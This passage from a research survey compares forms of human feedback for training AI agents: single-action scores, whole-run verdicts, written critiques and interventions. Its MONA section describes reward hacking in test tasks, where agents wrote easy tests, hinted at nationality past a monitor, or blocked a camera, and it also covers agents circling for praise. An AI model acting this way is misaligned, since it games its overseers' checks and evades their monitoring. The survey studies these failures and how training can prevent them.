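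The researchers plotted short clips of play so that similar-looking clips sat close together, and coloured each clip by its score. In the two searching games, neighbouring clips often had very different scores. The pattern was weaker in bowling, which is shorter and changes less on screen. The plots support the claim that similar behaviour got inconsistent scores, but they don't show why. Changing standards, random noise or lapses of attention would each produce this pattern, and clips that look alike may differ in a way that mattered to the person scoring them.

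Ji and Chen's remedy is to compare only scores that a person gave at nearly the same time. They take ten consecutive clips, covering five seconds, and compare every pair, which gives 45 comparisons. They treat two clips as equal if their scores differ by less than 5 percent of the scale. When the person's feedback was good, reward models built this way trained better agents than models that predicted the raw scores. Combining the models of all 50 people worked well even when individual feedback was poor. In the harder games, the resulting agents beat ones trained on an expert-designed reward.

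COACH, a method that James MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017, instead accounts for the changing standard. Zhang and colleagues explain that it treats a score as a measure of how much better or worse an action was than the agent's usual behaviour. An agent that has learned to find the goal would then be expected to get less praise for doing so again. TAMER would treat the same drop in praise as a change of mind about the action. TAMER's interpretation can also lead an agent to repeat actions just to collect praise, a problem that comes with judging single actions.

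### What silence means

How much a learner can infer from the absence of an intervention depends on whether the supervisor was watching, and the log looks the same either way. Suppose that 10 percent of an agent's steps are bad, and that an attentive supervisor stops 95 percent of the bad steps and none of the good ones. If the supervisor is always watching, a step that passes without an intervention has a 0.6 percent chance of being bad. If the supervisor watches half the time, the chance is 5.5 percent, and if nobody is watching, it is 10 percent.

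*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, a group that may not be typical. In sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns and pushed back after another 45.7 percent, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A turn is everything the agent does in reply to one message, which averaged about ten actions in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Most objections therefore resemble a verdict on a segment more than a label on a step, unless the user says which step was wrong.

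An interruption doesn't always mean that the agent made a mistake. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, had 20 people each complete 20 tasks with an agent that operates a web browser. People took over to fix errors and break loops, but also to get past obstacles such as captchas. Some realised what they wanted, such as a particular brand of toothpaste, only after watching the agent. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) points out that users also add to, revise or withdraw their requests partway through. A traveller who decides to take the train instead will stop a flight booking even if the agent is handling it correctly, and a learner that treats interventions as evidence of falling value will rate the booking lower.

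Guo and colleagues also found that people differ in how they supervise. Some stepped in early and handed control back, some alternated with the agent throughout, and some took over late and finished the task themselves. A fourth group rarely stepped in. The researchers left this group out when they trained models to predict interventions. Someone who rarely steps in would leave a run alone whether the agent did well or badly.

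What it means when a user doesn't intervene also depends on the user's experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. They seem to have switched from approving each action to watching for problems. When they let a step pass, they may therefore be trusting the agent without having judged that step.

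Less skilled users are often silent because they haven't noticed a problem. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) defines an invisible failure as one that the user doesn't catch or react to. The user may even thank the AI for it. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), 85.6 percent of failures were invisible among the least fluent users, compared with 22.1 percent among highly fluent users. Other users notice a problem but leave without saying what was wrong. Anthropic found that novices abandoned 19 percent of the coding sessions that ran into trouble, while more expert users abandoned 5 to 7 percent.

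People can also reject an agent's work in ways the chat log doesn't record. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 coding sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected. This count excludes cases where a developer quietly discarded the output or edited the code directly. The log showed a resolution in only 9.33 percent of the episodes, so the fact that a developer stopped objecting is poor evidence that the agent fixed the problem.

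Some systems nevertheless treat acceptance as evidence. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built a simulated user from each of 89 recorded coding sessions, using what the real user had said and the results the user had implicitly accepted. They then replayed the sessions with one agent told to repeat the actions the user had objected to and another told to avoid them. The agent that avoided them won 66.3 percent of the comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The simulated users therefore captured something about why the real ones objected. But in about half of the replays, the simulated users also asked for work the real user had never requested.

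The *SWE-chat* logs link each session to the code that the developer finally saved, which allows a partial check on acceptance. Developers kept 59.4 percent of the code that agents wrote and discarded about 30 percent, perhaps sometimes without telling the agent. They kept 65 percent in sessions where the agent wrote practically all of the saved code and 56 percent where person and agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could mean better code or less scrutiny. Code from the sessions where the agent wrote practically everything introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, about three times the rate for shared work. A learner that treated saved code as approved would have counted those vulnerabilities as approved too.

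## What does a written critique carry that a score does not?

A developer can explain in one sentence where the fault in an agent's code is, why it matters and what the agent should have done. Discarding the code without comment gives no clue about what was wrong. Most training methods can't use written feedback directly, so they convert it into revised answers, scores or new instructions, and each conversion loses some of the information. People also write down only some of the faults in a run.

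### Place, fault, reason and alternative

A critique can have up to four parts: the place where something went wrong, the fault, the reason it counts as a fault, and a better alternative. Here are two invented critiques of run A from the business trip.

- **Of the whole run:** "The trip is well organised, but she asked to be able to cancel, and she can't get all her money back."
- **Of step 2:** "This ticket is non-refundable, and she asked for one she could cancel. Buy the flexible fare on the same flight."

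| Part | Critique of the whole run | Critique of step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Not stated | Step 2, to which the comment is attached |
| Fault | Some of the money is lost if she cancels | The ticket is non-refundable |
| Reason | She asked to be able to cancel | She asked for a ticket she could cancel |
| Alternative | None | The flexible fare on the same flight |

The run's score of −3 contains none of these parts. But it does show how serious the error was, which neither critique mentions.

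A critique of a whole run can locate an error without naming a step, as long as its description fits only one. Here, only the ticket, the hotel and the transfer cost money, so the critique narrows six candidate steps to three, which provides 1 bit of information if all six were equally likely. If the log shows that the hotel and the transfer allow free cancellation, only the ticket is left.

A written comment often fits several actions, as "The trip cost too much" could apply to every purchase. A critic may also describe the consequence of a mistake instead of the mistake. When the coding agent built its website in the wrong folder, the comment "The site isn't in the repository" would describe what came to light at step 23, not the failed command at step 2. The critic may not know the cause, since people who study long failed runs often disagree about it. Some faults can't be tied to any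 step because they are omissions, such as a visa check that the agent never made.

### When words beat a reward

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much harder a task becomes when the feedback has fewer parts. In its example, a learner has to find a hidden sequence of L correct steps, with |S| options at each. The paper measures difficulty by the *transfer eluder dimension*, which is roughly the number of attempts that can each still teach the learner something new. The last column below gives this number for six steps with ten options each, ignoring constant factors.

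| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows as | 6 steps, 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is correct | \|S\|^L | 1,000,000 |
| Place of the first error | \|S\| × L | 60 |
| Correction of the first error | L | 6 |
| All the correct steps | Constant | 1 |

Suppose each step in a task has ten options. With only a pass or fail, the learner may have to try every combination. If a critique shows where the first error is, the learner can fix one step at a time, with up to ten tries for each. If the critique also gives the right option, the learner needs only one try per step.

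The reason for a fault is useful only when the learner faces another trip, and in this example it has just one problem to solve. "Buy the flexible fare" is bad advice for a traveller who wants the cheapest ticket, but an agent that knows why the flexible fare was better can check what each traveller asked for.

Text isn't always better than a reward. Xu and colleagues prove that learning from text is no harder than learning from rewards if the text can distinguish between any two accounts of the task that predict different rewards. Comments that only mention an agent's tone would fail this condition if the reward depended on the bookings. The proof also assumes that the learner understands the text and that, on average, the true account of the task fits the comments at least as well as any false one. If people complained about wrong tickets but rarely about badly placed hotels, a learner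 that takes silence as approval would conclude that the hotels were fine. The paper's experiments only compare ways of using text feedback in the games Battleship and Minesweeper, so they don't test whether text beats rewards.

### Imitating a revision

One way to train on a critique is to have a model revise its work and then imitate the revision. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, did this with summaries of Reddit posts:

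1. A language model summarises a post.
2. A person describes the single most important shortcoming of the summary.
3. The model writes five revisions with this comment in view.
4. The model picks the revision that it judges to follow the comment best.
5. GPT-3 trains on the post and the chosen revision, without the comment.

After GPT-3 was trained on revised summaries of 5,000 posts, evaluators preferred its summaries to human-written ones 31.3 percent of the time. The figure was 28.9 percent after training on human-written summaries and 27.3 percent after training on the unrevised summaries. These gaps are small given standard errors of 1.7 points.

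A reward model trained on comparisons did better than any of these when it chose the best of 64 summaries, though this takes far more computing for each summary requested. Using it to choose among 64 summaries from the model trained on revisions raised the figure to 50.8 percent. This suggests that critiques and comparisons contain partly different information.

Much of a critique can be lost before training starts. The most important shortcoming was fixed in 49.6 percent of randomly chosen revisions and 57.4 percent of the revisions the model picked, compared with 30.8 percent when the model did not see the critique. So GPT-3 often trained on revisions that still had the fault the person had pointed out.

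Even a perfect revision does not record which action was wrong or why. If the agent in run A repeats the trip with a flexible ticket and then imitates the new run, it imitates the hotel choice and the calendar entry just as much as the ticket, because nothing in the new run shows that the ticket is what changed.

Comparing the work before and after each edit preserves information about where the problem was. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in a model's answers and gave reasons. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each version to the one before. Neighbouring versions differ in little besides one passage, so the comparison shows what needed to change.

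The researchers compared the resulting models using Elo ratings, based on 263 human judgements.

| Training data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 1383 |
| People's choices between two complete answers | 1465 |
| Original answer and a version with one edit | 1525 |
| Original answer and the final rewrite | 1612 |
| Every pair of neighbouring versions | 1634 |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 169 points means winning about 73 percent of the time. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap between training on neighbouring versions and training on people's choices runs from 4 to 247 points, which corresponds to win rates of 51 to 81 percent. The difference between the last two rows isn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that keeping the edits separate helped. The reasons affect the trained model only through the rewrites.

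### Turning comments into scores

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, turned comments on marked passages into numbers. Annotators marked errors in answers to factual questions, and three reward models learned to find them. The first gives each part of a sentence +1 if it is relevant, coherent and free of repetition, and −1 otherwise. The second scores each sentence for factual accuracy. The third gives the whole answer one score for completeness, since missing information has no passage to mark.

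The researchers also trained a model in the usual way, on the same annotators' preferences between complete answers. Annotators rated the model trained on marked errors better overall than this one in 30.5 percent of cases and worse in 24.5 percent, with the rest tied. Its answers were more complete in 19.5 percent of cases and less complete in 9.5 percent. The completeness reward model predicted which of two answers was more complete 70.9 percent of the time, while the ordinary reward model predicted overall preferences only 57.2 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that an overall judgement of a long answer is more ambiguous than a judgement of one kind of error.

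The scores show where a fault is and what kind it is, but they lose most other information. A trivial factual error and a dangerous one both score −1. Annotators labelled only one error per passage, so a statement that was both irrelevant and false counted only as irrelevant. They also wrote corrected answers, but only the completeness model was trained on them. *Text2Grad* (2025) scores smaller units of text, using a reward model that writes critiques and turns them into a training signal for individual tokens (words or pieces of words).

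A method can also score the *features* of a task instead of passages. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) measured how positive or negative a person's comments were about each feature and used the results to estimate the person's reward function. In the ticket-and-message example, comparisons couldn't show which of the two actions the traveller valued, but a comment like "I'm glad I can cancel, but I don't need the texts" could. A method like this still loses any remark about something that isn't on its list of features. If the list leaves out refund terms, the first half of her comment has no effect.

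### Answering again with the critique in view

A model that can use a critique to improve its answer doesn't necessarily answer better when there is no critique. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that rewarding the answers both before and after a critique improved the second answer but usually did little for the first. They therefore trained the model to give its improved second answer without seeing the critique.

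Each second answer gets a score equal to its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. If a quarter of the first answers are right, a correct second answer scores 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. Using the average of the *second* answers would remove the training signal whenever the critiques worked so well that every second answer was right.

In another version, the model also learned to predict the critique. The table compares both versions with ordinary reinforcement learning from rewards and with Feedback Descent, a method that improves text without changing the model. All figures are for first answers, given without a critique.

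| Task | Before training | Rewards only | Feedback Descent | Imitate second answer | Predict critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 5.5% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 41.5% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Stories (LitBench, out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.25 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains were large for puzzles and stories but only a few points for mathematics. When the researchers replaced the critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, the model trained on its second answers did worse. So the improvement came partly from the wording of the critique, not just from the chance to try again.

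However, the critiques came from a model with 235 billion parameters, while the learner had 8 billion. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the stronger model's knowledge, and a hurried person might write less useful critiques. Imitating the second answer also loses any point in the critique that the model ignored when it revised, while predicting the critique lets the learner train on the whole text.

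Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback without asking for a second answer. The model rereads its first attempt with the feedback in view, and each token gets a score:

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here π is the model's probability of writing token y_t, x is the task, f is the feedback, and y_{<t} is everything written before that token. The score is negative if the feedback makes the token less likely.

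In one example, the model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The feedback didn't point to a line of code, but the negative scores fell on the few tokens that contained the mistake. The same could happen with the critique of run A as a whole. Suppose the critique lowers the agent's chance of choosing the non-refundable ticket from 30 percent to 3 percent. That choice then scores log(0.03/0.30) ≈ −2.3, while a hotel choice that stays equally likely scores 0. The model has inferred where the mistake was, which the critic didn't specify, but it might be wrong.

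This method solved 48.8 percent of a set of programming problems, compared with 41.2 percent for an improved version of GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same credit. The feedback consisted of automatic error messages and failed tests. It also included a correct solution if another attempt had found one, so not all of the gain came from descriptions of faults.

Scoring each token separately can miss the decision that caused the problem. Suppose an agent limits its search in step 1 to an airline that sells only non-refundable tickets. When it reviews its steps with the critique, it objects only to step 2. Training then changes step 2, where no good choice is left, but not step 1. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, proved that this can lead to a worse policy. In their two-step example, scoring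 each token separately leads to an average reward of 0.33, while passing later objections back to earlier choices leads to 0.40.

They also showed that moving a model towards its own critique-guided behaviour can make it worse, even if that behaviour is better on average. In an invented example, an agent buys a good ticket (worth 1) 10 percent of the time, a passable one (worth 0.5) 50 percent and a bad one (worth 0) 40 percent. When it sees a critique, it almost stops buying passable tickets. The percentages become 40, 1 and 59, and the average value rises from 0.35 to 0.405. A small, idealised training step under Hübotter and colleagues' basic objective would then take probability mostly from passable tickets and give about 73 percent of it to bad ones, which lowers the average value.

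### Rewriting the instructions

Critiques can also improve an agent without training, by changing its instructions. GEPA, a method published in 2025, has a language model read records of complete runs, describe what went wrong and propose new instructions to test. After run A, it might add "Check whether the traveller needs to be able to cancel before buying a ticket." This instruction keeps the reason in a form people can read and correct, but it leaves out most details of the run and doesn't change the underlying model.

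Song and colleagues found that Feedback Descent, which works only with text, beat training on rewards at writing stories but made no difference on logic puzzles. This suggests that text alone is enough for some tasks but not others. One possible explanation is that a few sentences can describe what makes a good story but can't give a model the skill to solve puzzles it nearly always gets wrong.

### What people leave out

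No conversion can recover a fault that the critique doesn't mention. Scheurer and colleagues asked for only the most important shortcoming, which makes critiques quick to write but leaves out everything else. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) found that among industrial agent runs with unsupported claims or actions, 48.7 percent had more than one type. A critique of run C that mentions only the distant hotel leaves out three equally serious errors, and a learner that treats the other steps as approved will repeat them.

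People also say little about what went right. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer but only 0.5 liked ones. A model that revises its work from such comments has little guidance about what to keep.

Different people also mark different passages. When four annotators marked the same 100 items, their agreement on exact passages and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this doesn't mean the annotators disagreed, because they weren't asked to mark everything and might have accepted each other's comments. Agreement is higher on larger units. Wu and colleagues' annotators rarely marked exactly the same words, but for 83 percent of sentence parts they agreed on whether there was an error of relevance, repetition or coherence. Nearly half of the parts in the training data had such an error, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected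 for chance) of roughly 0.66.

People may also agree more when they check a critique than when they write one. In Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, language models commented on steps taken by customer-service and coding agents, and three data scientists judged the comments. On the 15 runs that all three checked, their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. They judged 1,131 comments in all:

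| Verdict on the comment | Share |
|---|---|
| Right place and sound reason | 49% |
| Right place but poor reason | 26% |
| No error there | 25% |

About a third of the comments that pointed to a real error therefore explained it badly. A bad explanation does no harm if a method only turns the comment into a −1 for the step, but a method that rewrites the instructions could turn it into a rule. AI models wrote these comments, so people's critiques could be better or worse. The study also didn't measure how many errors the models missed.

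People can also sincerely give reasons that did not drive their judgement. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. A rater who dislikes a run because it ended badly might blame the choice of hotel, and the written reason would hide the bias.

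No study appears to have directly compared critiques of whole trajectories with critiques of single actions. CH-Wang and colleagues compared comments on passages to choices between two complete answers, and Song and colleagues used only critiques of complete answers. A direct test would have people critique the same runs both ways, then train identical models on each set of critiques. The method for turning critiques into training data would need to preserve where each fault occurred, because training a model to imitate a revised run would discard much of the difference between the two kinds of critique.

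## What do judgements of single actions miss?

Someone who comments on one action at a time can point out a wrong ticket and explain why. But they can miss faults that don't lie in any single action, and misjudge good decisions that look bad at first.

### Faults that only show across steps

Five things can be invisible to a person who looks at one step at a time:

- *Repetition.* Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026), in *iOSWorld*, tested agents on a simulated iPhone. One agent had to set an alarm for 6:45, and swiped down on the time picker 38 times in a row without ever setting the time. Any one of those swipes looks like a sensible way to turn the picker.
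- *Contradiction.* A chatbot says that it has never had a pet, and six messages later it describes walking its dog. Either message is fine without the other.
- *Wasted effort.* Another agent on the simulated iPhone had to work out a user's commuting habits and enter them in a spreadsheet. It looked through the ride app, the emailed receipts and the bank transactions, all of them relevant, and used up its 50 steps before it had finished the spreadsheet.
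- *A plan made of harmless steps.* A coding agent writes tests that are correct but very easy, then writes a poor program that passes them.
- *An early sacrifice.* A booking agent spends $60 on a rail card, which looks like an unnecessary expense until the card takes $150 off the tickets.

How much a step judge misses depends on what else the judge can see. Someone who has read the log so far can catch the chatbot's second message about pets. Repetition is harder to label even with the full log, because the third swipe may be reasonable and the thirty-eighth is not, but no particular swipe is the first mistake. Jang and colleagues tried flagging any three near-identical actions in a row, but for the stronger agents this also flagged harmless scrolling. The log so far isn't enough for the easy tests and the rail card, because the judge has to predict what the agent will do next.

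### Rating chatbots by the turn or by the conversation

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared five ways for paid online raters to judge chatbots. Each speaker had six turns per conversation.

- *Pairwise, per turn:* the rater chats, sees a reply from each of two chatbots at every turn, and picks the better one. The conversation continues from that reply.
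- *Pairwise, per conversation:* the rater reads two finished conversations that people had with the two chatbots, and picks the better chatbot.
- *Pairwise, self-chat:* the same, except that each chatbot was talking to itself.
- *Single, per turn:* the rater chats with one chatbot and marks whether each reply is good.
- *Single, per conversation:* the same rater scores the chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end.

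Smith and colleagues compared BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, with three variants. One had no minimum reply length and so wrote shorter replies, one had only 90 million parameters, and one was trained on Reddit posts but not further trained on dialogue. They expected the full BlenderBot to be the best of the four, so they treated a higher win rate for it as a sign of a more sensitive method. Each cell below gives the full BlenderBot's win rate in percent on one of three questions: which chatbot the rater would prefer to talk to, which seems more human, and which is more interesting.

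| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against no dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, per turn | 74 / 79 / 84 | 49 / 54 / 55 | 93 / 93 / 85 |
| Pairwise, per conversation | 77 / 77 / 85 | 56 / 61 / 59 | 70 / 54 / 59 |
| Pairwise, self-chat | 82 / 83 / 73 | 55 / 55 / 57 | 66 / 61 / 64 |
| Single, per turn | 55 / 52 / 60 | 59 / 52 / 55 | 64 / 62 / 60 |
| Single, per conversation | 58 / 59 / 65 | 60 / 66 / 64 | 71 / 73 / 70 |

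Choosing between replies turn by turn was by far the best way to detect the lack of dialogue training. Smith and colleagues suggest that someone in the middle of a conversation easily notices a reply that makes no sense in context. The difference between the large and small models was subtler, and methods that covered the whole conversation detected it slightly better. Pairwise methods were best at detecting differences in reply length, probably because raters could see the two chatbots side by side.

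The per-turn figures are somewhat inflated because they leave out the first turn and count which chatbot won more of the remaining turns in each conversation, which magnifies a small but steady lead. Counting each turn separately lowers the figures from 93, 93 and 85 percent to 82, 84 and 75 percent, still higher than any other method's. The raters who chose between replies were also taking part in the conversation, while those who compared whole conversations were reading someone else's. That difference may matter as much as how much behaviour each judgement covered.

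The two single-chatbot methods avoid this problem because the same person gave both kinds of rating. With these methods, the rating of the whole conversation had the higher win rate in all nine comparisons. But it also had five levels instead of two, and its results varied more between batches of ratings.

Judging a single turn can be misleading. On the first turn, raters preferred the smaller model's reply about 70 percent of the time, possibly because it was more likely to begin with "Hi" or "Hello". Over the other five turns, they preferred the larger model's replies slightly more often than the smaller model's.

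Smith and colleagues caution that three pairs of models are too few to support a general rule. The chatbots were also far weaker than today's, which seldom write replies that make no sense in context. Per-turn comparison might therefore have a smaller advantage now.

### An automatic judge that sees one screen at a time

Jang and colleagues compared two automatic judges with people on 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6. Four people divided the runs between them and graded each against a list of criteria, 1,094 in total. GPT-5.4 Mini graded the same runs as both automatic judges. As the first, it read the full run, including every screenshot and action. As the second, it looked at each step separately, with one screenshot and the agent's action and reasoning, and passed a criterion if it found it satisfied at any step.

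| Comparison with people | Full run | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa for task success | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Kappa for single criteria | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Criteria passed that people failed | 79 | 188 |
| Criteria failed that people passed | 69 | about 20 |

The last figure in the table is derived from the step-by-step judge's overall agreement of 81 percent. This judge seldom missed a criterion that the agent had met, but it passed many that the agent had not. Much of that leniency probably comes from the rule for combining its answers. Suppose the judge wrongly passes a criterion on 1 percent of screens, independently each time. Over 34 steps, the average length of this agent's runs, it would wrongly pass the criterion 29 percent of the time. A criterion also stays passed if the agent later undoes its work, for example by cancelling a reservation it just made.

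The experiment shows that this way of using an automatic judge was too lenient, but it doesn't show that people judge steps badly. All the human graders reviewed complete runs, so nobody knows how they would have graded separate screens. The automatic judges were also measured against those human grades, which favoured the judge that saw the same material as the graders. A person who labels steps usually remembers the earlier ones, while this judge started afresh on every screen.

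### Checklists and overall ratings in medical training

Medical educators have long compared itemised judgements with overall ones. A trainee might operate on a model or resuscitate a manikin while an examiner fills in a checklist, marking each action as done or not done, and a global rating scale for the quality of the performance. *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covers 45 studies that used both, with 1,819 trainees in total.

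Examiners agreed with one another about equally well on checklists (0.81, where 1 is perfect) and on global ratings (0.78). The two kinds of score correlated at 0.76. They usually separated experienced trainees from beginners equally well, but when they differed, global ratings usually did better. Global ratings of the same trainee were also more consistent from one exercise to another (0.80, compared with 0.69 for checklists). Ilgen and colleagues suspect this is partly because each exercise had its own checklist, while the global scale stayed the same.

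Results vary widely between studies. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, the checklist had poor reliability and correlated at only 0.19 with the global rating. Only the global rating was related to trainees' scores on a knowledge test. But in *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians doing heart scans, the checklist was more reliable than the global rating and gave separate scores that could serve as feedback. Its items had five levels instead of the usual two, which may explain why it did better than most checklists.

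Checklists can reward thoroughness over skill. A trainee who completes every listed action, but slowly and in a clumsy order, gets full marks. An examiner giving a global rating can lower the mark for this, or for a dangerous mistake that isn't on the list.

These studies are only loosely comparable to judgements of AI agents. The global scales had six items on average, so they were more detailed than a single verdict on a run. The checklists covered actions chosen in advance, so they resemble the subgoals in *OSWorld-Pro* more than labels on the actions an agent actually took. In 39 of the 45 studies, the same examiner filled in both forms, so one score may have influenced the other. Almost all the studies assessed technical skills.

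### Going in circles for praise

Step judgements cause a further problem when an agent trains on them, because people tend to praise more than they criticise. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, looked at 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. All but one gave more positive than negative reward, including eight whose Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

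If the praise along some route outweighs the criticism, and the route leads back to where it began, the agent can go round it forever. Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits* problem. Suppose a circuit earns an average of 0.5 per step, and the discount factor is 0.99, so that each later step counts for 1 percent less than the one before. The circuit is then worth

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.99} = 50$$

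Suppose the agent could instead reach its goal in ten steps, earning 1 for each step and a bonus of 10 at the end. That is worth only about 19, because the praise stops when the task ends. With a discount factor of 0.7, the circuit is worth 1.7 and the goal 3.6, so the agent would finish the task.

Knox and Stone tested this with reward models learned from 19 of the people who had trained the car. When the agent gave later rewards full weight, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, even though the agents collected more predicted praise than before. These people had trained an agent that considered only immediate praise, so they might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one. A second experiment therefore used the same kind of agent for training and testing, a robot looking for water in a small maze. The more weight the robot gave to later rewards, the less often it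 reached the water. Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained a positive circuit, including half of the models learned from people who had criticised more than they praised.

Circling is an extreme case of the padding that occurs whenever step scores are added up. One remedy is to make the agent consider only the immediate reward. This worked best in the maze, but the trainer then has to micromanage the agent, because the agent learns which move to make but not what the goal is.

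Another remedy is to send the agent back to the start when it reaches the goal, so that finishing doesn't end the praise. With this change, far-sighted robots did as well as short-sighted ones and learned more about the goal. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of 19 successfully trained robots with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. But the change worked much less well when the robot mainly updated its estimates for nearby squares, as it would have to in a large task. The robot had received praise in squares it already knew, so it rated them above squares it had never visited.

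### Scoring progress

A trainer can also score how much closer each step brings the agent to its goal. An agent that walks in a circle then loses as much as it gains, as with potential-based shaping. To score steps this way, the trainer must estimate how far away the goal is, which may be hard in an unfamiliar task.

Progress scores can also discourage early sacrifices, depending on how the agent learns from them. If the agent adds up its scores, buying the rail card doesn't lower its total, because the later savings make up for the setback. If it considers only the immediate score, it will never buy the card unless the trainer has already counted the savings in that score.

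Some learning methods work only with particular kinds of feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) compared three methods in a 10-by-10 grid world. TAMER, which chooses the action with the best predicted feedback, did poorly when the feedback was only the reward for the current step. It also had trouble when the feedback measured how much better an action was than the agent's usual behaviour, although it has done well with such feedback in other experiments. The other two methods learned successfully from both kinds of feedback.

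### Approving a step for where it should lead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine a short-sighted learner with a far-sighted judge. An overseer rates how useful each action is likely to be for the rest of the task, without waiting to see what it leads to. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action by its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. Under MONA, the agent chooses the action a in situation s that maximises only

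$$r^{I}(s, a) + r^{A}(s, a)$$

where the first term is the immediate reward and the second is the overseer's approval.

The purpose is to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high return from an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps working together. Under MONA, an agent gains nothing by preparing a trick for later, because the later reward doesn't count towards the earlier action. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three tasks built to make such tricks possible:

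- *Code and tests.* A language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program. It earned rewards for valid tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write easy tests, and its programs did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its programs were better.
- *Loan decisions.* A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher it reported "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but for an otherwise identical English one it warned of "very little disposable income". With MONA, nationality didn't affect the decisions.
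- *Boxes and a camera.* An agent in a grid world had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training, it blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in for a double reward. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended.

Both methods used the same rewards for each step, so scoring every step was not enough to stop the tricks. The difference came from whether later rewards could influence earlier actions. The two tasks with language models had only two steps each, so they are a limited test for an agent that takes hundreds.

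The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In one version of the loan task, approval depended on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from each rewritten application, and the hints about nationality came back. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the safest approach is for overseers to ask whether the action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. Asking how useful the action will be if the agent carries on is less restrictive, since people can often recognise a good plan they couldn't carry out.

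MONA doesn't prevent tricks that fit within one step. In the coding task, a model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Steps therefore have to be small enough for the overseer to judge reliably, and the overseer has to judge all of them or train a model to do so.

The method also limits what an agent can learn. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated that move poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. Similarly, an agent could learn to buy the rail card only if the overseer knew about the discount.

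## Which form of feedback teaches most per hour of human work?

In an hour, one person can compare about 900 pairs of short video clips, or find the root cause of failure in about two long agent runs. Few researchers have tested which use of the hour helps a learner more. Most experiments give each form of feedback the same number of items instead of the same amount of time, and many use simulated raters, which take no human time. The available evidence favours segments of moderate length over single steps and whole runs, and marking errors over correcting them.

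### How much to show at once

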